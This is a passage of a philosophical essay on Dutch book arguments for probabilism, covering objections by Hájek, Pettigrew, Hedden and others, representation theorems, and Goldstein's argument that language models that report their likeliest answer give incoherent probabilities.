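3. For a simple agent, a set of odds offered at the same time is defective if it allows a set of bets that is logically certain to leave the agent with less money.
4. If a simple agent's beliefs sanction as fair each of a set of odds, and the set is defective, then the beliefs are rationally defective.

It follows that a simple agent whose credences violate the axioms has rationally defective credences. The first premise is the Dutch book theorem. The second is a judgement about justification, and it applies to both sides of a bet. A simple agent with a credence of 2/3 in P should regard it as fair to win $1 if P is true and lose $2 if it is false, and equally fair to lose $100 if P is true and win $200 if it is false. The third premise depends only on the agent's own values, since a simple agent that is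 certain to lose money is worse off according to those values.

The package assumption appears again in the fourth premise. Christensen argues that whether a bet is acceptable shouldn't depend on anything that doesn't affect the values at stake. A simple agent values its millionth dollar as much as its first, so the outcome of one bet doesn't change the value of winning or losing another. Bets that are acceptable separately should therefore be acceptable together.

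He tests this on a simple agent with credence 1/3 in P and 1/3 in not-P. These credences sanction selling a $3 bet on P and a $3 bet on not-P for $1 each. The agent collects $2 and is certain to pay out $3. Someone might object that each price is fair, the pair is not, and the beliefs are fine. Christensen replies that Maher's additional premise isn't part of his own argument, and that the fourth premise draws on the more general idea that beliefs should fit together. People might accept that idea without having a view on whether the probabilities of incompatible propositions are additive.

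This is a fair account of how the argument could persuade someone who is undecided. The fourth premise is also more modest than Maher's, because it requires only that something be wrong with beliefs that sanction $30, $30 and $50, not that those beliefs recommend paying $60 for the pair. But an opponent who has thought about additivity and rejected it will say that the three prices conflict only if prices must add, and the argument gives them little reason to reconsider. Christensen grants that non-probabilists can contest his premises and that the argument is far from conclusive.

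An opponent might instead attack the second premise. Some theories of evidence, such as the one Glenn Shafer published in 1976, let a person with little evidence believe P and not-P to degree 1/3 each and leave the remaining third uncommitted. Such a person might buy a $3 bet on either proposition for $1 but demand $2 to sell one. Nobody can make a sure profit against this person, because buying both bets costs the person $2 and returns $3, and selling both brings in $4 and costs $3. The Dutch book appears only if a single number fixes both prices, and Shafer's followers deny that it should.

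There are no simple agents, so one might also wonder why their failings matter to anyone else. Christensen answers that simple values only make the defect easy to see. He places the defect in the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences, and people with complicated values can hold the same beliefs. He considers replacing money with goods worth a fixed amount of utility to the agent at the time of payment. That would extend the argument to everyone, but he suspects it would also make the premises less obvious.

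### What kind of inconsistency

The philosopher of science Susan Vineberg observed in 1998 that Christensen's notion of sanctioning was vague. In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she notes that the Dutch book theorem leaves open how credences connect to bets and what kind of fault a sure loss reveals. Ramsey hoped to extend the logic of consistency to partial beliefs, but it isn't obvious what inconsistency could mean for them. Two full beliefs are inconsistent if they can't both be true. A credence of 0.3 in rain isn't true or false in that way, because it is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one.

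Each defence offers a different substitute. For Armendt, the inconsistency is between two evaluations of the same option, which is a practical matter and presupposes an agent that makes choices. Howson and Urbach come closest to ordinary logic, since a person can believe "these odds are all fair" and be wrong. Given the principle that fair bets make a fair set, that belief can't be true of the prices $30, $30 and $50. But the contradiction depends on the principle, so a person who rejects it hasn't contradicted himself. Christensen looks for a norm that does for graded beliefs what deductive consistency does for full beliefs, and he thinks it is enough for the norm to agree with intuitions about fair bets. He doesn't claim that incoherence is inconsistency in any familiar sense.

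Logicians often call a set of sentences inconsistent if the sentences can't all be true under any interpretation of their non-logical words. A later paper, *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015), borrows more directly from this definition. It counts an agent as incoherent if and only if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The agent with credence 1/3 in P and in not-P fails this test, because exactly one of the two bets pays out whatever P means. On a strict reading, the agent in the election example passes, because "the incumbent wins" and "the challenger wins" exclude each other only because of what the words mean. Under an interpretation that made both true, the agent would gain $90 instead of losing $10. To restore the sure loss, one would have to write the second claim as "the challenger wins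 and the incumbent does not".

Mahtani finds that the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms still succeed on this definition, but the one for Reflection, a principle that requires people to endorse their own future credences in advance, fails. The definition is useful for sorting good Dutch book arguments from bad ones. But it still refers to accepting a set of bets as fair, so someone who accepts each bet but rejects the set can still object.

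### Sure gains

Hájek's "Scotching Dutch Books?" (2005) raises a further objection, that the sure gains in his "Czech book" make the standard argument invalid even if we accept all its assumptions about betting. In the running example, the agent is sure to gain if it sells the bets on A and on B and buys the bet on "A or B", all at the same prices as before.

| State | Bet on A, sold for $30 | Bet on B, sold for $30 | Bet on "A or B", bought for $50 | Total |
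|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −$70 | +$30 | +$50 | +$10 |
| B is true | +$30 | −$70 | +$50 | +$10 |
| Neither is true | +$30 | +$30 | −$50 | +$10 |

The agent considers each trade fair and is certain to gain $10. An agent with coherent credences can never guarantee a gain using only trades it considers exactly fair. If the fact that only violators face a sure loss showed that violating the axioms is irrational, then the fact that only violators can have a sure gain should show that it is rational. Both premises are true, so an argument that relies only on the first is incomplete.

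Hájek's repair, which lets agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, removes this parallel. A coherent agent with credences of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B" regards the two sales in the table as fair. It values the bet on "A or B" at $60, so buying it for $50 is favourable. The agent accepts all three trades and makes the same $10, so the chance of a sure gain no longer distinguishes the incoherent agent from the coherent one.

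After the repair, incoherent agents are still open to a sure loss and coherent agents are not. Every bet that a coherent agent accepts now has an expected gain of zero or more, so the proof of the converse theorem still rules out a sure loss. The repaired argument does not need a parallel claim about sure gains. The repair does not support the package principle, which the argument still needs because the incoherent agent has to accept the whole set of bets.

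Defenders who treat the loss as a symptom have less need of this repair. The agent values the two bets at $60 and their equivalent at $50, which makes both the $10 loss and the $10 gain possible. For Armendt, the gain is therefore as good evidence of a divided mind as the loss. For Howson and Urbach, odds that guarantee the agent a profit are unfair to whoever is on the other side. On both views the gain is also a sign of the fault, so defenders don't have to decide whether it makes up for the loss.

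### Judging credences by their results

Anyone who condemns incoherent credences for their consequences has to consider which bettors the agent will meet. An agent that met as many careless bettors as cunning ones, and made the trades above with each, would break even. Whether its credences help or harm it depends on whom it meets, which the credences do not determine. A critic could consider only the worst case, but would then need a reason to ignore the best.

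Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, rejects this whole way of arguing, and his objection would still apply if there were no sure gains. His example is Joachim, who has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. On the usual assumptions, Joachim will buy a £100 bet on the first claim for £50 and sell a £100 bet on the second for £40, so he will lose at least £10. Pettigrew considers six possible strengths for the link between a credence and a bet, and finds that any link strong enough for us to blame the credences is too strong to be true.

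Pettigrew agrees with Christensen that people can have the credence and refuse the bet, which would rule out a necessary link between the two. If the link is only very likely to hold, the sure loss may rarely occur. Suppose someone has credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. The sure loss requires all 1,000 bets. If each credence has an independent 99 per cent chance of leading to its bet, the person makes all the bets about once in 23,000 attempts. It is hard to see why such a rare outcome should discredit the credences.

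Pettigrew then turns to links of the kind Christensen favours. Suppose the link is that rationality requires or permits Joachim to bet on his credences. Pettigrew argues that the argument then undermines itself. If its conclusion is true, Joachim's credences are irrational, and rationality requires him to correct them rather than bet on them, so the premise that linked them to the bets is false.

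A reader's comment on Pettigrew's post suggests avoiding the problem with an argument by contradiction. If Joachim's credences are permissible, he may act on them, so he may make the two bets. But nobody may choose a sure loss, so his credences must be impermissible. This version isn't self-defeating, because it never claims outright that Joachim may make the bets. However, it infers that he may make both bets from the fact that he may make each one, and an opponent of the package principle would object to that inference.

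The remaining possibility is that each credence gives Joachim some reason to bet, which other reasons can defeat. Pettigrew accepts this link but thinks it shows nothing about the credences. For example, someone may believe that a car is two years old and that it has done 200,000 miles. The first belief gives them some reason to buy the car for £5,000, and the second gives them some reason to sell it for £500. If they acted on each belief without considering the other, they would make a mistake and lose £4,500, even though there is nothing wrong with the beliefs.

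This is a serious objection to any argument that moves from separate reasons to a defect in the whole, but the car case differs from Joachim's. A buyer who considers the age and the mileage together can arrive at a sensible price without giving up either belief. Considering his two credences together doesn't help Joachim in this way. The bet on "Sarah is an astrophysicist" pays out whenever the other bet does, and sometimes when it doesn't, yet he has half as much confidence in it. He can decline to trade, but if he keeps both credences and prices each bet accordingly, he will put a lower price on the better bet. This gives some support to Christensen's view that the odds reveal a lack of fit between the beliefs themselves.

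### Which agents the diagnosis covers

The diagnosis assumes that the agent already has degrees of belief. Armendt says it would be a mistake to expect a Dutch book argument to prove "out of thin air" that anyone has them. He assumes that agents have credences that guide their actions, and uses bets to show what is wrong with those credences. Christensen assumes less. His agents need not have preferences, but they must still represent the world as more or less likely to be one way or another.

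Suppose an editor copies odds on an election from three newspapers onto one sheet. The first implies a probability of 0.3 that the incumbent wins, the second 0.3 that the challenger wins, and the third 0.5 that one or the other wins. A bettor who could trade at all three prices would be sure of a profit. But the sheet has no beliefs, and there may be nobody who holds all three opinions, so the sure profit doesn't show that anyone's beliefs are defective. Similarly, a clerk with no opinion about the election who is ordered to trade at these prices can face a certain loss of $10 without having incoherent credences. A spectator who holds all three opinions has incoherent credences even if he never bets. The diagnosis applies only to an agent whose credences sanction the prices as fair, whether or not it bets.

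## Belief and utility inside a betting price

A tester who wants to know what an agent believes can often observe only its betting prices. Suppose that a woman who has $100 will pay at most $38.20 for a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. Her price could mean that she values every dollar equally and has credence 0.382 in heads, or that she thinks the coin is fair but dislikes risking a large part of her money.

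An agent's betting price depends on its credences and on the utility it attaches to each outcome. Anyone who knows the utilities can work out the credence from the price, but the price alone doesn't determine either. Dutch book arguments avoid this problem by assuming that the agent values every dollar equally. This assumption is reasonable in a theorem, but relying on it to infer a particular agent's beliefs is risky.

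The difficulty comes from the Humean separation, the view that belief and desire are distinct states that jointly produce choice, with neither determining the other. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe beliefs on this picture as cognitive attitudes and desires as emotive ones. A belief reflects the weight a proposition has in someone's representation of the world, and a desire reflects how much the person would prefer the proposition to be true. If the two can vary independently, someone's credence in A can fall while their need for money if A is true rises, and the price they would give for a bet on A may not change. The same applies to a language model that quotes prices, unless, as some writers claim, its outputs involve no desire.

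### Whether desire is a separate state

Some philosophers reject the separation and think that a belief about what is good can also move someone to act. Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, argues against them. He defends the Humean thesis that people are "moved entirely by desire" and do what will serve their desires according to their beliefs. Lewis stated one version of his opponents' view as an equation, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, which identifies a rational person's desire for A with their credence that A would be good. In that paper and another in 1996, he tried to show that the equation can't keep holding as the person learns in ordinary ways.

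A short version of the proof starts by letting G be the proposition that A would be good. The standard theory that Lewis used calculates the value of A by supposing A to be true, so learning A doesn't change how much the person desires it. The thesis then implies that learning A doesn't change their credence in G either. Suppose the person has credence 0.5 in A and 0.5 in G, and the two are independent, so this condition holds. The person now learns only that at least one of them is true. Their credence in G rises to 2/3, but their credence in G on the supposition of A is still 0.5. The thesis requires these to be equal, so it no longer holds after this harmless piece of evidence.

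The opponents can respond in several ways. According to *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, they can adopt a version of causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, or say that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe what they call the indexicality loophole. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, "A would be good" may express different propositions before and after the agent learns something. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, thinks the opponents never needed the equation. Both sides can say that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. As *Desire Expectation Invariance* notes, Lewis recognised that refuting his equation would not refute every view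 that links belief and desire.

Learning whether desires follow expected goodness would help a tester little. If they did, the price of a bet on A would depend on the agent's credence in A and on its beliefs about how much good the money would do. Those beliefs would replace utility as the second unknown, but the tester would still have only one price from which to infer both unknowns.

### Coherent credences, apparently incoherent prices

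The woman with the coin shows how a careless test can indicate a Dutch book that doesn't exist. Suppose her credence in heads is exactly 0.5 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Each doubling of wealth is then worth the same to her, so going from $50 to $100 matters as much as going from $100 to $200.

If she buys the bet for b dollars, she ends up with 200 − b after heads and 100 − b after tails. At the highest price she will pay, the prospect is exactly as good as keeping her $100:

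½ ln(200 − b) + ½ ln(100 − b) = ln 100

This is the same as (200 − b)(100 − b) = 10,000, which gives b = $38.20. If she sells the bet for s dollars instead, she has s left after heads and 100 + s after tails. The lowest price she will take solves s(100 + s) = 10,000, which gives s = $61.80. A bet on tails has the same buying and selling prices as the bet on heads.

Suppose a tester asks only what she would pay for each bet, and records the answer as her price for both buying and selling. The tester records $38.20 for heads and $38.20 for tails, or $76.40 for a pair of bets that is certain to pay $100. The tester then reports that a bettor could buy both bets from her and make a sure profit of $23.60. But she would never sell at those prices. At the prices she would accept for each bet alone, the bettor would pay $123.60 for the same $100.

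A bettor who buys the two bets from her one at a time doesn't make a sure profit either. Once she has sold the bet on heads for $61.80, she will have $61.80 if the coin lands heads and $161.80 if it lands tails. Selling the bet on tails would even this out, so she will now sell it for as little as $38.20. The two sales bring in exactly the $100 she has to pay out. Her prices violate the package principle, since the bet on tails is worth $61.80 to her on its own and $38.20 after the other sale, but her credences are coherent throughout.

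De Finetti's advice to keep the stakes low works well here. With a $1 stake, her buying price is about 49.9 cents and her selling price about 50.1 cents, so the imaginary profit shrinks to a quarter of a cent. Asking for both prices also helps. If they differ, the tester can infer that neither is simply the credence, but not why. Shafer's followers have a gap because they have little evidence. Changing the stakes can help the tester identify the cause, because a gap due to a dislike of large losses closes as the stakes fall, while a gap due to thin evidence need not.

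### Coherent prices that are not the credences

Betting prices can look perfect and still be misleading. In a coherent version of the election example, an agent has credence 0.3 that the incumbent wins, 0.3 that the challenger wins and 0.4 that an outsider wins. She is a civil servant who expects to lose her job if the outsider wins, which would make each dollar worth twice as much to her. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility. To separate this from the problem with the coin, we assume that within each state, each additional dollar is worth the same to her.

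Suppose she pays x dollars for a $100 bet on the incumbent. The prize is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 to her in expectation. She pays the x dollars whoever wins, including the outsider, so the expected cost is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 2)x = 1.4x. She is indifferent when x is 30/1.4, or about $21.43.

| Winner | Credence | Worth of a dollar | Credence × worth | Price of a $100 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | $21.43 |
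| Challenger | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | $21.43 |
| Outsider | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | $57.14 |

These prices add up to $100. She prices a bet on "the incumbent or the challenger" at $42.86, which is the sum of the separate prices, and she will buy or sell at any of them. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But a tester who divides by the stake will wrongly conclude that her credences are about 0.214, 0.214 and 0.571, and that she thinks the outsider will probably win.

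The remedies that worked for the coin don't help here, because the civil servant's buying and selling prices are equal and the size of the stake makes no difference. Another person might actually have credences of 0.214, 0.214 and 0.571 and value money equally in every state. The civil servant's expected utility from any set of bets is 1.4 times that person's, so the two will make the same choice among any monetary bets.

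To separate them, a tester would need a prize that is worth the same to the civil servant whoever wins, and would need to know that it is. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with currencies in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990). Suppose an agent cares about yen, and expects a dollar to buy 200 yen if the outsider wins and 100 yen otherwise. If it has the civil servant's credences, its dollar prices are the same as hers, but its prices for bets in yen are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of the stake. Both sets of prices are coherent, and the bets alone don't show which set matches the agent's credences.

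### Incoherent credences, coherent prices

An agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. By the pricing rule used so far, it will pay $60 for a $100 bet on either, so it pays $120 for a pair of bets that returns $100. But suppose that it works out the expected value of each bet from the credences it has. If it pays x dollars for the bet on A, it gains 100 − x if A is true, which has credence 0.6, and loses x if A is false, which also has credence 0.6:

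0.6 × (100 − x) − 0.6 × x = 0

The bets on A and not-A each work out to a price of $50. The agent pays $100 for the pair and gets $100 back. Its credences are incoherent, yet a bettor can't profit from these prices.

The first calculation weights the losing outcome by 0.4, which is 1 minus the credence in A, and ignores the agent's own credence of 0.6 in not-A. Brian Hedden objected to this step in "Incoherence Without Exploitability" (2013). He thinks an agent should judge any action, including a bet, by the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome, even if those credences are incoherent. Pettigrew named the objection in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018). He also gave the name Ramsey's Thesis to the other rule, on which a credence of 0.6 always means a price of $60.

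A defender can't stipulate that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, because that is part of what the Dutch book argument is supposed to establish. Hedden concludes that the argument works only against agents that already meet this requirement.

Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, worked out exactly which incoherent agents escape. They imagine a friend who rejects probabilism but is otherwise as obliging as a bookmaker could wish. He will bet on almost anything and even accepts the package principle. He only insists that the fair price for a bet on A, per dollar of stake, is

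q(A) = c(A) / (c(A) + c(not-A)),

because this is the price at which he expects neither side to gain. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him if and only if these quotients obey the probability axioms. Wroński and Godziszewski show that this happens under three conditions. His credence in a contradiction must be 0, his credences in a proposition and its negation must never have opposite signs, and the quotients must add up for incompatible propositions.

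Some agents with very odd credences avoid a Dutch book. In one example, the credences in three exclusive and exhaustive possibilities are −1/3, 2/3 and −1, and the credence that one of the three is true is −3, yet the prices are still 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the stake. Other agents can be Dutch-booked even though their credences look much more sensible. An agent with credence 1/3 in each of three possibilities and 1/2 in each pair of them has a betting quotient of 2/5 for each single possibility. It will pay $40 for each of three $100 bets, exactly one of which pays out, and lose $20.

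Under the new rule, whether the agent from earlier sections, with credences of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", is open to a Dutch book depends on its credences in the negations. If those are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the prices are the same as before and the agent can still be made to lose $10. If its credences in not-A and not-B are 0.9 instead, the prices for A and B fall to $25 each, the price for "A or B" stays at $50, and the agent avoids the Dutch book even though its credences are more incoherent. An agent with nearly coherent credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in three exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.399 in their negations, can still be made to lose ten cents on $100 bets. Being open to a Dutch book under this rule is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent's credences are from coherent ones.

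The agent that lost $20 could try to avoid the loss by calculating every expected value from its credences in the three single possibilities and ignoring its credences in the pairs. It would then pay $33.33 for each bet and break even. Wroński and Godziszewski reject this method. A bet on a proposition pays out if the proposition is true and loses if it is false, so they think the relevant credences are those in the proposition and its negation, not those in the finer possibilities that make it up. They accept that this is debatable. The choice matters because an instruction to maximise expected utility is incomplete for an incoherent agent unless it specifies which credences to use.

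### Pettigrew's replies

Pettigrew uses this gap against Hedden. In his example, Cináed must pay £4 for either a bet that pays £10 if it rains or a bet that pays £10 if it doesn't. His credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. But he also has credence 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, 0.3 in wind without rain and 0.3 in neither. If he calculates from the first two credences, his expected gain is £2 from the bet on rain and nothing from the other. If he calculates from the four finer credences, the values are reversed. A norm that required him to maximise expected utility would require both choices, and he can make only one. Pettigrew suggests that maximising is only permitted. Hedden had considered cases like this and blamed the credences, which is close to conceding that they are defective whether or not anyone bets on them.

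Intuitions about prices don't settle whether Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility is the better rule. Under Ramsey's Thesis, someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation must pay £98 for a £100 bet on the proposition. That seems foolish, since they consider a loss of £98 as likely as a gain of £2, and expected utility sensibly caps the price at £50. But suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry tomorrow, while Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and Esther has 0.99. Under expected utility, both should pay any price up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain, because neither gives any weight to losing. Surely Dima may refuse to pay £99 for a bet she thinks has a one per cent chance of paying out.

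Pettigrew's more conciliatory reply is that an agent may follow either rule. The Dutch book argument can then restart from the claim that an incoherent agent is permitted to pay each price in the book. It also needs the premise that credences are irrational if they even permit a series of choices sure to leave the agent worse off. Pettigrew expects that anyone who condemns credences for demanding such a series will also condemn them for permitting one. That seems right, but a critic of the package principle will still object to the step from being permitted to take each bet to being permitted to take them all.

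His other reply drops the bets. Suppose that expected utility is the correct rule for everyone. An incoherent agent may then be safe from Dutch books and still choose badly in other ways. Pettigrew borrows an agent from Hedden that faces three possible states, which he labels w₁, w₂ and w₃. The agent has credence 0.7 in w₁ and 0 in "w₂ or w₃", but also 0.8 in "w₁ or w₂" and 0 in w₃. It must choose between two options with these utilities:

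| Option | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

Option A is better in every state, but the agent prefers B. Pettigrew says a Dutch book is bad because refusing the bets would have been better whatever happened, so this preference is the same failure in another form. The argument doesn't need the package principle, because it involves only a single choice.

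He proves more generally that an agent that maximises expected utility always ranks an option above one that is worse in every state if and only if its credences are those of a probability function multiplied by some constant above 0 and no greater than 1. The "if" half holds because multiplying all the credences by a constant multiplies every expected utility by that constant, which preserves their order. For the other half, suppose that an agent's credences add up to different totals under two ways of dividing the possibilities. The agent with credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A has a total of 1.2, but if it is certain of "A or not-A", its total for that undivided possibility is 1. Given a choice between $55 for certain and a bet that pays $50 if A is true and $51 if not, it values the sure $55 at 1 × 55 = 55 and the bet at 0.6 × 50 + 0.6 × 51 = 60.6. It therefore takes the bet and ends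 up at least $4 worse off.

The remaining agents have credences that are all too low by the same factor, such as 0.9 in every tautology and 0 in every contradiction. Maximising expected utility never leads them to choose badly, so Pettigrew returns to the example of Dima. If Ramsey's Thesis gives the right price whenever the credence in the negation is 0, such an agent will sell a £100 bet on a tautology for £90 and lose £10. Wroński and Godziszewski would see less to correct, because they regard assigning 1 to tautologies as a convention. Pettigrew takes 1 to stand for the highest possible confidence, and on that reading an agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology really does lack confidence in it.

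The argument without bets also has a weak point. If the agent choosing between A and B measures utility from a different zero, so that every figure in the table falls by 77, option A comes to 0.7 and option B to −2.4, and the agent chooses correctly. Such a shift would not change a coherent agent's choice. Pettigrew's theorem covers all possible options, so the incoherent agent would still make mistakes in other choices. But an agent could avoid every such mistake by always calculating from its credences in the most detailed possibilities, as long as some of these credences are above 0. Its credences in broader propositions would then not affect what it did, and it would be hard to explain in what sense it had them.

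### Preferences in place of bets

Maher's alternative to Dutch books starts from preferences in general. His book *Betting on Theories* (1993) devotes a chapter to a representation theorem, a kind of result Leonard Savage made famous in 1954. Its axioms require, among other things, that preferences be transitive, that they cover every pair of options, and that if two options have the same outcome in some state, that outcome not affect the choice between them. Further axioms make the range of options rich enough to measure fine differences. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function for which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. In Savage's version, the probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

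This solves the problem of two unknowns by using many choices instead of one price. The woman with the coin shows how. Offer her $100 on heads or $100 on tails, at no charge. She is indifferent, and since the prize is the same, her credence in each must be 0.5. With that settled, the coin can measure her utilities. She is indifferent between keeping her $100 and a toss that would leave her with $61.80 or $161.80, so the utility of $100 lies halfway between the utilities of those sums. Enough comparisons of this kind trace out her logarithmic curve. The curve then gives her credence in anything else. If she will pay at most $21.91 for a $100 bet on some proposition, her credence in it is

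(ln 100 − ln 78.09) / (ln 178.09 − ln 78.09) = 0.30,

and not 0.219. No bettor or guaranteed loss comes into it, and nothing has to add up across bets.

Savage's result depends on his axioms, which can be disputed. Someone with too little evidence to compare two gambles may have no preference between them, and a critic can deny that rationality requires one. The theorem also assumes far more preferences than any test on finitely many choices can reveal. And the first step with the coin assumed that $100 is worth the same after heads as after tails. The corresponding assumption is false for the civil servant. If her credence in the outsider were 0.2 instead of 0.4, she would still prefer a prize that depends on the outsider to one that depends on the incumbent, because 0.2 × 2 is more than 0.3. Savage's method would then put even her credences in the wrong order. His probability function is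 unique only because he represents her with a utility function that is the same in every state, and her preferences between monetary bets satisfy his axioms whether or not her utilities are actually like that.

### Zynda's other belief function

Secchi (2014), in "The main two arguments for probabilism are flawed", argues that the Dutch book argument depends on an ad hoc premise and that the argument from representation theorems contains an invalid inference. Lyle Zynda had already identified a gap in the second argument in "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000). The theorems show that a person with suitable preferences can be represented as having probabilistic credences and maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that the person has those credences, because other representations fit the same preferences.

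Zynda's example replaces the probability function p with a belief function b, where b(A) = 9p(A) + 1. It runs from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a tautology, and it isn't additive. If A and B are incompatible and each has probability 0.3, then b is 3.7 for each and 6.4 for "A or B". The choices stay the same if the decision rule changes too, for instance to one that subtracts 1 from each value of b before using it as a weight. Each option's value is then nine times its expected utility, so the ranking is the same.

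The same trick works with functions that are harder to dismiss than b, which could be seen as just p in different units, as Fahrenheit is Celsius in different units. Suppose the strength of a belief is the square of p, which still runs from 0 to 1. The beliefs in A, in B and in "A or B" then have strengths of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.36, and an agent that weights outcomes by the square roots of these numbers will price the bets at $30, $30 and $60. The agent with 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A is a less contrived example. It prices both bets at $50, so anyone who applied a theorem to its bets on A would infer credences of 0.5, which it doesn't have.

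Zynda concluded that representation theorems can support probabilism in only a few ways. A defender can give up the idea that numerical degrees of belief are real features of a person's mind, or treat only comparisons of confidence as real. Otherwise the defender needs some other reason, such as simplicity, to think that the probabilistic representation is the true one. Simplicity favours plain expected utility over a rule with square roots, but it is less clear that simplicity should decide what somebody believes when the question was whether that person is rational.

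Maher could give an answer of the first kind. He regards credences and utilities as a way of interpreting preferences, and attributing them to a person is correct if they belong to the interpretation that makes the best sense of what the person prefers. On that view there is no hidden fact about whether the person "really" has p or its square. But this comes close to abandoning the Humean separation. If credence is only part of the best summary of someone's preferences, it is not a distinct state that helps to produce them, and Christensen's agents that have beliefs but no preferences would be impossible. Someone who keeps the separation has to treat p and its square as rival hypotheses about the agent. Both lead to the same choices, so any evidence for one over the other would have to come from something other than bets.

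## The argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

Bets alone can't show whether an agent's credences are a probability function or the square of one. For a language model we have further evidence, because engineers know the procedure that turns its internal calculations into answers. In the 2024 preprint *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this procedure guarantees incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences, however large the model becomes. He also uses the result to question whether anything inside a language model could be a belief. His examples work, but incoherence is guaranteed only under narrower conditions than the title suggests.

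### How a model picks an answer

A language model takes a string of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) After "long explanations of AI are", a model might give "dull" a probability of 0.4, and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. The system then needs a rule for choosing a word. Greedy selection always picks the most likely word, here "dull". Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so "dull" comes up four times in ten. ChatGPT samples, after discarding the least likely words. To write a longer answer, the system adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process.

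Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that token probabilities measure how likely a word is to appear next in a text, not how strongly anyone believes a proposition. Goldstein connects the two with a condition he calls semantic coherence. A model is semantically coherent if its probabilities for answers derive from probabilities for the propositions that the questions express. For example, its probability for "yes" after "is A true?" must equal its probability for "no" after "is A not true?". If A and B are incompatible and "yes" has probability 0.4 for each, then "yes" must have probability 0.8 for "A or B".

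Actual models don't always meet this condition. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" may be unable to answer who the first woman in space was. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and it affected GPT-4 much less than GPT-3. Goldstein takes semantic coherence to be part of ideal rationality, and claims that a semantically coherent model can still give incoherent answers.

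In the example just given, greedy selection outputs "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B". These answers can't all be true. Some philosophers would accept this inconsistency, because they think a reasonable speaker may assert whichever answer is most likely. The same pattern is harder to defend in an agent's bets.

### The likeliest answer and the mean

Suppose a tester asks the model how likely A is, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each possible answer is itself a probability and has its own token probability. In Goldstein's example, the model divides its weight among three probability functions.

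| | Weight | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second function | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third function | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted mean | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each function is coherent. The first has the most weight, so greedy selection outputs its figures for A and for B. But the other two both assign 30% to "A or B", which gives that answer a token probability of 0.6. The model therefore outputs 30% for "A or B", although its figures for A and B add up to 70%.

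Goldstein says that if the model gives probability 0.4 to A being 30% likely and 0.4 to B being 40% likely, semantic coherence requires it to give at least 0.4 to "A or B" being 70% likely. This is true in his example only because the same probability function assigns 30% to A and 40% to B. If different functions assigned those figures, the 70% answer might have no weight.

To turn the answers into bets, he tells the model that it is playing a casino game with $1,000 and that every dollar is worth the same to it. He then asks the model for its betting price for a $100 bet. If its token probabilities follow the pattern in the table, the model buys the bet on A for $30, buys the bet on B for $40 and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. The later payments cancel, as in the election example, so the model loses $40 in every state.

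A person who was unsure which of the three functions gave the objective chances would do something else. Under a rule that David Lewis called the Principal Principle, the person's credence in A would be the mean of the possible chances, weighted by how likely each is to be correct:

0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%

The same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of 21% and 25%. The means always add up correctly, because a weighted mean of probability functions is itself a probability function. The incoherence therefore comes from reporting the most likely answer instead of the mean, rather than from uncertainty. Reporting the medians would also be incoherent here, since they are 20%, 20% and 30%.

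Goldstein adds that sampling makes the incoherence worse. If three separate sessions each sample an answer from the table, the answers add up only about 17 per cent of the time. But the average of many sampled answers approaches the mean, so a forecasting service that asked each question a thousand times and published the averages would be almost exactly coherent with the same next-word predictor. The argument therefore applies to systems used to get one answer per question, as most people use them, but not to every system built on next-word prediction.

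### Cycles in what a model chooses

The same mechanism can produce cyclic preferences. Goldstein imagines a model that must choose between two of three actions, A, B and C, and divides its probability among four rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
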